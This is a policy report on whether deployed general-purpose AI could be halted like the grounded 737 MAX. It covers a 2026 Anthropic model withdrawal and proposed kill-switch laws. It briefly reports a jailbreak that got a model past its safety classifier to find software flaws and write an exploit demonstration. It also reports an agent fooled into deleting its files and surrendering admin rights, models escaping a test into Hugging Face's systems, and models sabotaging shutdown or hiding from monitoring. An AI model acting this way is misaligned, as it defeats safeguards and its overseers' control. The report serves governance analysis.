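# How halting general-purpose AI differs from grounding a product fleet

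## What a fleet grounding is and what halting AI would mean

A fleet grounding is an order that takes every unit of one product type out of service until its operators meet a stated condition. The term comes from aviation, where a regulator that learns something alarming about one aircraft may forbid the whole type to fly. In an ordinary recall, by contrast, the product may stay in use while the maker repairs it. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the cars received an over-the-air software update and all stayed on the road, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026) by the legal scholar Perez.

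Halting AI means stopping AI systems that are already running. Public debate tends to confuse this with slowing the development of new ones. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed ways to pace the development of more capable systems, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez observes that such proposals leave open how anyone would stop a system that is already running.

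Regulators have quickly taken large numbers of dangerous machines out of service before, so it is natural to infer that they could do the same with AI. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX best fits this inference.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a twin-engined passenger jet. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

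China's regulator grounded the type the next day, 11 March. On 12 March, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended all MAX flights in Europe from 19:00 UTC and barred foreign airlines from flying the type commercially into, within or out of the EU. EASA (2019) explained that, at that early stage of the investigation, nobody could rule out that similar causes had contributed to both accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation listed China, Ethiopia, the UK, Indonesia, Australia and Singapore among the countries that had taken similar action by then.

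The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) resisted grounding the aircraft until 13 March. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) described the order as a retreat, because the agency had until then kept reaffirming that the aircraft was safe. The FAA said it changed its position because new information from the Ethiopian wreckage, together with refined satellite tracking data, suggested that the two flights had something in common, though investigators had not yet established what.

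The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), takes up two pages of the US government's official gazette. It bars US airlines from flying the two models anywhere, and everyone else from flying them in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that a flight-tracking map showed about three dozen of them in the air when the news broke. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers, for instance to a storage base. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate, and an individual or small firm risked a penalty of up to $13,333 for each flight. The order had no end date and would remain in force until the FAA found that the emergency was over.

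A week later, the FAA sent other countries' regulators a count of the grounded aircraft and their operators. Its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) gives totals of 387 aircraft worldwide, including 74 on the US register, and 59 operators, whose names fit in one paragraph.

The US grounding lasted twenty months. On 18 November 2020 the FAA issued its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), which tied the return of existing US aircraft to an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to everyone who operates a given type. The directive required corrective action before further flight, which included new flight-control software, a sensor test and a readiness flight, according to Aviation Week's *Global Regulatory Update, Nov. 22-28, 2020* (2020). Airlines also had to retrain their pilots. Perez stresses that the grounding began a sequence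 of investigation, repair, validation and conditional return, which in his view has no equivalent in AI governance.

### The argument from precedent

Perez calls the MAX order "a pure example of an emergency halt", because it withdrew a whole class of deployed automated systems at once, on preliminary evidence. Someone who wants to draw a lesson for AI from such cases can put it in two premises and a conclusion:

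1. Regulators have withdrawn whole classes of deployed machine from service within days.
2. AI is like those machines in the respects that made the withdrawals possible.
3. So society could halt AI too.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Besides the MAX, the FAA also grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries, and let it fly again once operators had modified the battery system.

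The conclusion is only about what society could do, and somebody may accept it while doubting that anyone would act in time. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay written soon after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, raises this doubt. Whoever can shut an AI down will usually stand to lose money by doing so, and will face pressure from colleagues and customers to leave it running. The benefit of a shutdown is an accident that never happens, for which nobody gets credit. So the decision is put off until it is nearly too late, as happened when NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold in 1986, and when the mayor of New Orleans delayed the evacuation before Hurricane Katrina. The MAX gives this worry some support, since the FAA was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground it. But the FAA did so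 three days after the second crash, once other countries had acted and the evidence pointed to a shared cause. Reluctance delayed the grounding but did not prevent it, so an argument about what is possible can hold even when people are very reluctant to act.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, so it matters what could weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of analogical reasoning. Two things are alike in certain known respects and the first has some further feature, so the second plausibly has that feature too. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and counting similarities and differences can't test it, because many of them are irrelevant. For example, the relation "has the same colour as" among swans is formally just like the relation "is congruent with" among line segments, but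 it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

Philosophers have proposed tests of relevance instead. In 1966, Mary Hesse required that the second case must not be known to lack the essential properties and causal relations of the first. Her example is the theory of heat, which physicists had built on an analogy with fluid flow. Conservation is central to the theory of fluids, so when heat turned out not to be conserved, Hesse thought the analogy had to be abandoned. Her test is weak because it leaves "essential" undefined, and what is essential surely varies with the conclusion being drawn. Paul Bartha's 2010 version deals with this by requiring the advocate to first explain how the known features led to the result in the original case. Any feature that explanation relies on is critical, and if the new case lacks one, the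 two cases have a critical disanalogy. Other differences, however striking, do not affect the argument.

The fact that a 737 has wings and a chatbot doesn't leaves the argument from precedent intact, because the wings played no part in getting the fleet grounded. Another difference is that an aircraft is a physical object and a trained AI model is a computer file. This weakens the analogy if it means the file can keep running somewhere after a halt is ordered. Telling which differences matter requires an account of what the MAX grounding relied on.

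### Seven conditions that made the grounding work

The following list is original to this report and applies Bartha's procedure to the documents of the MAX case. For each step of the grounding, it gives the different facts that would have made the step fail.

1. The class can be named and counted. "737-8" and "737-9" are entries on a certificate, and the FAA knew how many aircraft carried them. The class also hung together for a reason. The two models share nearly identical design features, according to the order, and that is why trouble in two aircraft was a ground for distrusting the rest.

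2. Every unit is with a known operator who obeys. An airline flies by permission of a state and cannot easily hide a jet. No single order covered the world, however. The FAA could bind US carriers and US airspace and nobody else, and the worldwide grounding was the sum of many national decisions taken within days of one another.

3. Users have something else. American Airlines had 24 of the aircraft, and on the day of the order it set about rebooking the passengers affected. They could fly in another type of aircraft, or with another airline, or go later.

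4. The order can be given and enforced without the product. The FAA's officials needed offices, telephones and a legal power. Matters would have stood differently if its inspectors could reach the airports only by 737 MAX. That would have been a circular dependency, the condition in which carrying out a halt requires the thing being halted.

5. The product does not act against the order. The defect in the MAX involved software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, and the way it interacted with a sensor and with the pilots. Dangerous as that was in flight, it had no bearing on whether an airline could keep the aircraft on the ground. Law has long experience of people who evade orders, sometimes with the help of machines. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, but the scheme, as Perez remarks, was that of its managers and engineers, and the cars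 had no part in devising it.

6. A stopped unit is safe. A parked airliner hurts nobody. An airliner in mid-air is another matter, and for that reason the order let aircraft finish their flights. Engineers speak of a safe state, a stopped condition that does not itself cause further harm, and some machines reach it only with difficulty. The operators of a chemical plant cannot simply cut the power, because the running process keeps heat and pressure in check. In July 2013 a crew left an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions directed. The engine had been feeding the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people.

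7. The fault can be found, fixed and tested. The FAA needed none of this in order to ground the fleet, but it did need it in order to end the grounding. With no prospect of a repair the order would have amounted to a permanent ban, which is a much harder thing for a regulator to impose on preliminary evidence.

AI could fail some of these conditions and still be possible to halt. If nobody can say what belongs to the class or find the operators, or if the product can evade the order, the order fails at least partly. If users have no substitute, or if stopping a unit causes damage, the order can still take effect, but the harm may be more than any government will accept. If nobody can repair the fault, the halt still holds but lasts a long time.

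### What there is to halt

Unlike an aircraft, which is a single object in one place, an AI service has several parts, often controlled by different people or organizations. A halt may stop some of these parts but not others.

The central part of an AI system is the model. Developers make it before release by training, a process in which a computer adjusts an enormous set of numbers until together they turn inputs, such as a question, into useful outputs, such as an answer. The finished numbers, called weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A halt has to stop inference, which happens every time somebody uses the model. A general-purpose model is one that people use for many unrelated tasks, from drafting letters to writing software.

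Users of a hosted model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, send requests over a network, while the developer or a cloud firm keeps the weights. The firm that runs the model can take it out of service by no longer answering requests, because users have no copy to fall back on. But more than one firm may run the same model. Second Thoughts describes a hypothetical engineer who has to switch off GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Besides ChatGPT, the engineer would have to account for several interfaces through which other companies' software called the model, data centres in various parts of the world, and a separate service that Microsoft ran for itself.

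Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The developer can take the file off its own website, but copies remain on other people's machines, and there may be no list of those people like the FAA's list of 59 airlines.

A model only produces output. To act on the world, it needs an agent program (engineers also call it a harness), which is ordinary software that calls the model, reads its output and carries out the requested actions. The model and agent program together make an agent. In Perez's example, a model told to send an email only outputs a request, and a program with access to the mail account sends the email. Agents vary in how much they do unsupervised. Some propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, while others run continuously and a human can at most override them.

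Because of this division, there are two ways to halt an agent. Someone can stop the inference, which leaves the agent program with nothing to call. Or they can stop the agent program by revoking its passwords, closing its account or cutting its connection. Perez argues that these conventional measures work whatever the model produces. After either kind of halt, tasks the agent has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent stay in force until someone deals with them.

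### Five levels of halt

"Halting AI" can mean anything from stopping one task to shutting down the whole industry, and the argument from precedent supports some of these meanings better than others. According to a common guideline listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker. The claim that society could withdraw one model is much weaker than the claim that it could withdraw all of them. Five levels are enough to distinguish such claims.

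At the lowest level, someone stops one running agent and everything else carries on. The operator may revoke all of the agent's authorizations, or take away its tools and leave it otherwise running. Stopping an agent can even be too easy. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

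The next level is halting one model for all its users. Microsoft did this in 2016 to Tay, an experimental chatbot, after Twitter users found out how to make it produce offensive posts. The company took Tay offline 16 hours after release, then accidentally put it back online a week later during testing. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all users after a US government directive. The 737 MAX grounding also belongs at this level, because it applied to one product type from one manufacturer, and Boeing's other airliners kept flying.

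A regulator may instead lose confidence in a developer and halt all of its models. California did something close to this in October 2023, when it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless taxis after one of the taxis dragged a pedestrian. A similar order against a developer of general-purpose models would also halt models that nobody had complained about.

A broader measure would halt all models over some threshold, whoever made them. The threshold might be the amount of computing power used in training or a score on a test of dangerous abilities. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose something about as broad, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones, until the field has justified confidence that it can proceed without catastrophe. Their moratorium covers development as well as deployment, so it is wider than a halt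 of models already running. They also want governments to build the technical and legal machinery for it, which they call an "Off Switch", well in advance, so they do not assume that a decision alone would be enough.

Precedents at this level are less encouraging than the MAX grounding. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A district court blocked it as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulted the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The district court found the department in contempt for doing so, but an appeals court reversed the finding. According to Perez, the first injunction blocked only that particular order and did not affect the department's power to impose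 a moratorium. A size threshold for AI would invite the same complaint, because models from different developers may be the same size without sharing a known fault.

The highest level is all general-purpose AI, hosted and open-weight, from the largest model in a data centre to a small one on a laptop. Every firm that serves a model and every person who has downloaded one would have to stop running it. Second Thoughts suggests that shutting down even a single AI, once it was deeply integrated into the world economy, might be like shutting off the Internet. A halt at this level would go further, because users would have no other models to turn to.

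## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The closest frontier AI has come to a fleet grounding was in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic responded the same day by withdrawing both models for all users, then restored them in stages over the next nineteen days. In some respects the case supports the argument from precedent better than the 737 MAX grounding does, though nearly all of that support is for halting a single hosted model.

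### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The difference mattered because, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people.

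One of the main safeguards is the classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors an exchange and blocks it when the request or the answer looks harmful. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around such protections. Researchers at Amazon wrote a report on a jailbreak in which their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of the report.

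Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive was an export control, a rule that restricts which foreigners may receive a country's sensitive goods and technology. It suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It cited national security but did not specify the concern.

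The directive did not stop Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company could therefore be sure of excluding foreigners only by cutting off access for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day for users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow as soon as possible. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus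 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead.

### How the case meets the conditions for a grounding

The withdrawal met the second of the seven conditions behind the MAX grounding, that the operators are known and obey orders, more easily than the MAX grounding did. Grounding the MAX worldwide took orders from many countries, whereas in June one company ended public access everywhere after receiving one letter. No foreign regulator had to agree, because users in every country sent their requests to models whose weights they did not hold.

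Halting a hosted model saved only the time that many countries take to act separately and the hours needed to land a fleet. The FAA's order also took effect at once, except for aircraft already in the air. The US government did not decide any faster in 2026. The FAA acted three days after the second crash, and the directive came three days after Fable 5's release.

Withdrawing the models required nothing closely comparable to landing a fleet, because an unanswered request normally leaves nothing in a dangerous state. The sixth condition, that a stopped unit is safe, was therefore easy to meet. Fable 5 also ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which a model edits files and runs commands, so the Friday afternoon withdrawal could have left some work half done. A half-finished change to a program is a nuisance, but a programmer can fix it or hand it to another model. Anthropic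 apologized to its customers for the disruption and reported no other damage.

The withdrawal barely tested the fourth and fifth conditions. A letter was enough to give the order, and the company's staff carried it out with all its other models still available to them. Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 played any part in its own withdrawal. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can cut off a model that does nothing to prevent it, but it provides no evidence about models that resist.

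The first condition, naming the class, was simple in one way, because the directive covered two products and Anthropic knew which they were. But the boundary is harder to defend than the one around the MAX's two variants, which shared the suspect design. Anthropic tested other models on the material in the Amazon report and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If the tests are right, the government withdrew the newest model with the ability that worried it but left many others with the same ability in service.

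The seventh condition concerns repair, which took Anthropic and the government less than three weeks, compared with twenty months for the MAX. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The MAX's new software was meant to remove the known cause of the accidents, whereas Anthropic's classifier closed one route around the safeguards. The company says that probably no model can be made immune to all jailbreaks. It expects people to find more, so a government that withdrew a model at each discovery would have to do so repeatedly.

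### Why a larger halt would be harder

The remaining condition is that users have alternatives, and in June they had many. Fable 5 was three days old. Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that must mainly be the number of people who could use it. Hardly anyone could have reorganized their work around it between Tuesday and Friday. The MAX, by comparison, had been carrying passengers for nearly two years, and airlines had built it into their timetables.

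In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi wrote that three days had been long enough for many people to learn to love the model and to miss it badly. He also expected it back within about two weeks, and wrote his review as if it were already available again. This is an enthusiast's disappointment at going back to a slightly worse tool, which is much less serious than a hospital or a bank losing a system it cannot work without. Anthropic published no figures on where its users went, but the obvious fallback was whatever they had been using on 8 June, since older Claude models and rival products were still available. Fable 5 itself was built to pass blocked requests to one of those older models, Opus 4.8.

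The withdrawal was painless partly because it stopped only individual models, the second level of halt. An order against all of Anthropic's models would have removed the fallback that most of its customers presumably used, and an order against every model above some threshold would have removed rivals' models as well. The June case doesn't show how disruptive either order would be.

The withdrawal was also only a partial halt. Anthropic kept the weights, since it was able to restore the service within three weeks. Some inference must have continued too, because the company compared Fable 5 with other models and CAISI tested the new safeguards before the public regained access. The FAA similarly permitted flights without passengers. Cutting off customers is enough when the danger is that they will misuse a model. The same measure would have done little to reduce the danger if the concern had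 been misuse by the developer's own staff or the model's actions inside the company's network.

Anthropic complied while saying publicly that the government was wrong. As a US company with a large business to protect and an interest in staying on good terms with its government, it was about the easiest case for a regulator. The withdrawal therefore did not show what would happen if a developer refused, delayed, or went to court before complying.

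The halt was also partly luck. The directive banned foreign users, and it led to a halt only because Anthropic could not tell who was foreign. A developer that had since learned to verify its customers' nationality could obey an identical directive and keep serving Americans, including any who wanted to use the jailbreak. The next use of the same power might therefore stop much less than this one did.

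### The dispute over evidence and authority

Anthropic had two complaints, that the evidence was too weak and that the process was improper.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws Fable 5 found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that internal and external testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The company argued that narrow jailbreaks exist for every model on the market, and that no frontier developer could release anything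 new if finding one were enough for a recall.

The government's letter did not explain its reasoning, so its case has to be inferred. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. A flaw in those safeguards is therefore more alarming than one in a weak model's safeguards, even if the first outputs it lets through are harmless. EASA had reasoned similarly about the MAX. The government's case is also slightly stronger because Anthropic's first statement mentioned only that the model had identified vulnerabilities, while its 30 June account acknowledged that the model had also written a working exploit demonstration in one case.

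This argument would justify a pause of some days while experts looked into the report. It is a less convincing reason to keep the model offline afterwards if, as Anthropic says, the experts found that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. Anthropic has the most to gain from this, though CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards lends the finding some support. The argument also does not explain why the directive covered Mythos 5. The Amazon report was about getting past Fable 5's safeguards, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to chosen partners.

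The two sides had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The June jailbreak would presumably have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things.

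Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, but that this directive met none of those standards. When the FAA grounded the MAX, it used a power that exists for aviation emergencies, and it published its order with reasons and said what would end it. Anthropic received a letter without details, issued under export controls, which are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands. Export controls already exist and work immediately, but they are a poor fit for a fault that an American user could exploit as easily as anybody else.

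### Who could order the next halt

Officials in several places have, or may soon have, a power better suited to the purpose, but only the European Union's is already law. Article 93(1)(c) of its AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where that is necessary and appropriate. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to the EU market, so a provider could comply by withdrawing the model there and still offer it elsewhere.

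The most developed proposal in the US Congress for halting deployed models is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*, the sponsors cited two reasons for the bill, the June export controls and an incident that OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. In that incident, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

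According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require developers to maintain the means to stop a model from taking new requests, cut off users, reduce its computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down entirely. The secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after a "covered incident", but the company, rather than the government, would carry them out. The order would have to be proportionate, so a restriction might come before a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, much as Fable 5's users went back to older models. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

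It is doubtful whether the bill would have applied in June. The incidents Anadolu lists include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer never intended, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A user persuading a model to bypass its safeguards does not clearly fit any of these. The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a three-day-old model, though regulators might count the earnings of a whole model family. Broadband Breakfast notes that even the Hugging Face breach might fall outside the bill, because it began during structured testing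 and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Critics doubt that the power would help even where it applied. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion, and that companies may treat the legal minimum as all the safety they need. The first point has some force for fast-moving attacks, which can be over before an official has consulted anyone. It is weaker for a fault that persists as long as the model is available, such as the one the June directive dealt with in an evening.

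By 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and a member must reintroduce it. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power is aimed more at development than at models already in use.

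The Senate's AI Emergency Button Act would give officials less power. Its Republican sponsor, Senator John Kennedy, wants every advanced model sold in the country to have a kill switch, but the developer would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul objected that AI will be in use throughout the economy and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy turned down Paul's offer of a committee to study the subject. The bill could still advance by the ordinary route, which takes longer and requires the Senate's leaders to make time for it.

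California has gone furthest in working out how such an order might proceed, but it has not yet given anyone the power to issue one. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 18 September 2026) only asked a state agency for recommendations by 16 November, including on whether the law should require a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organization continually checking that it works. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the resulting report proposes that state officials could order an immediate halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The halt would take effect before any court review, but the developer could challenge it and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat,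 lift the order once the danger had passed and investigate afterwards.

This would address much of what Anthropic objected to in June, since it sets a standard of evidence and gives the developer a way to contest the decision. It would also let a judge suspend a halt while the danger continues, as one did with the first drilling moratorium in 2010. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would step in only if a company refused to contain its own system, and that developers would have to show beforehand that they can shut their models down. None of it is binding until the legislature acts. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January.

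## One product type or a general-purpose technology

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX with a two-page order, partly because everyone concerned knew which aircraft "737-8" and "737-9" meant and what airlines used them for. People use AI for thousands of unrelated jobs, and no certificate lists what counts as AI. This difference matters for the first of the seven conditions behind the grounding, that a regulator can name the class an order covers and count its members.

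### What makes a technology general-purpose

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a general-purpose technology as one that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and makes further inventions easier. Electricity fits all three criteria. It reached factories, offices and homes, grew cheaper over decades, and made the refrigerator and the computer possible. The 737 MAX is far from meeting them, since airlines use it almost entirely to carry people and freight.

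AI's spread is easiest to follow in the United States, where the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated a much higher recent average of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees.

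Older figures are much lower, mainly because the Census Bureau asked a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. In February 2026, when the question covered any business function, about 30% said yes.

Estimates of AI use depend on whom a survey asks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's estimate that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of individuals who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The estimates differ partly because employees can use AI in a firm that has not adopted it, as Bonney, Breaux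 and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. An employer may therefore not know that its staff rely on AI, and nobody has a list of AI users comparable to the FAA's list of 59 airlines.

None of these rates measures how much a firm depends on AI. A shop that once used a chatbot to polish an advertisement counts the same as a company whose software calls a model all day. Bonney and colleagues studied depth of use through extra questions that the Census Bureau asked from November 2025 to February 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Use was least common in production, distribution and sourcing, where a sudden stop would presumably do the most harm. About 117,000 businesses answered, around 10% of those asked, so they may differ from the rest. The executives in the four-country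 survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had so far not affected employment or productivity at their firms.

AI almost certainly has the second mark, steady improvement. The older models that Anthropic's customers could fall back on in June had recently been among the best available. Developers also keep adding computing power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites forecasts that the amount available for AI would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

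The third mark, that the technology prompts other inventions, is harder to measure. Firms have built programming tools, customer-service agents and much else on top of general-purpose models, yet few executives can point to a gain in productivity. That is only weak evidence against AI being a general-purpose technology, because electricity and computers were also slow to raise productivity. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, found that productivity growth in the eras when the US economy took up those two technologies tended to be lower than at other times. The third mark matters most for a halt, because stopping a model also stops the products that other firms have built on it, including some that its developer doesn't know about.

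So AI already looks like a general-purpose technology in its reach and its rate of improvement, while most firms still use it lightly.

### Why a halt has to define its target

A grounding order can rely on work that regulators did years earlier. Before an airliner carries passengers, a regulator certifies its design, and the certificate defines what belongs to the type. The type has one use, and aviation authorities oversee all of that use.

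AI as a whole has no such certificate or regulator. Different agencies oversee medicine, banking and road traffic, and an agency can sometimes stop AI within its own field, as California did with Cruise's driverless taxis, but none is responsible for a model that works in every field at once. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. An authority that wants to halt more than one product must therefore first define what it is halting, and opponents can challenge that definition in court, as they did with the drilling moratorium of 2010.

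Anyone halting general-purpose AI must also find the systems the definition covers. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point notes in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and that anyone who wanted to shut it down would have to find all of it first.

There are four obvious places to draw the line, and each takes in harmless things and leaves out dangerous ones.

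An order against a named model is the easiest kind to write, and the June directive was one. It covers every use of the model, so people drafting letters with Fable 5 lost it along with people probing software for flaws. It doesn't cover other models with the same ability, and Anthropic's tests found several. A name also identifies a model only loosely, because the developer can change the model overnight. Fable 5 came back in July under the same name with a new classifier in front of it, and a developer could also retrain a model slightly and rename it. Aircraft makers have less freedom to do this, because a regulator must approve significant changes to a certified design.

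**A training-compute threshold.** Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model. It correlates roughly with ability, and a developer knows the figure before release. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to setting such a limit. The AI Kill Switch Act uses a version of it expressed in money. If a developer used a quantity *C* of computing, and the prevailing cloud price is *p* per unit, the bill's definition covers the system when

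*p* × *C* > $100 million.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses prevailing computing prices in its definition, so on a literal reading the same model can drop out of the definition as computing gets cheaper. A model that would cost $150 million to train today would cost $75 million once prices had halved, and it would be no less dangerous. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year, taking into account what the systems can do and how developers release the weights.

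Any training-compute threshold covers expensive models that worry nobody, such as one trained to forecast the weather. It also leaves out cheap models that can do the harmful thing, as Claude Haiku 4.5 could in Anthropic's tests. Training compute describes how developers made a model, whereas a halt has to stop people running it. Barnett and colleagues observe that once dangerous systems exist, governments would have to concentrate on inference, and limits on training would matter less.

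The bill's revenue test narrows its scope further. A lawyer at Reed Smith told TechTarget, in *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, that few companies will meet the test, which should reassure ordinary businesses. The bill also covers only companies that offer the system to outsiders, which is less reassuring because a company could keep its most capable model entirely for its own use and not be covered.

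Under **a capability threshold**, the order covers any model that can do some specified dangerous thing, such as replicate autonomously, meaning copy itself and keep running without human help. Of the four boundaries, this one follows the reason for a halt most closely. It is also harder to apply, and Barnett and colleagues expect that doing so would take significant effort. Many dangerous abilities also have legitimate uses. A test for skill at finding software flaws would cover Mythos 5 even when its Glasswing partners used it to protect their own systems. The same test would miss models that nobody had examined, and models that fail under test conditions but succeed when given better prompts or a better agent program.

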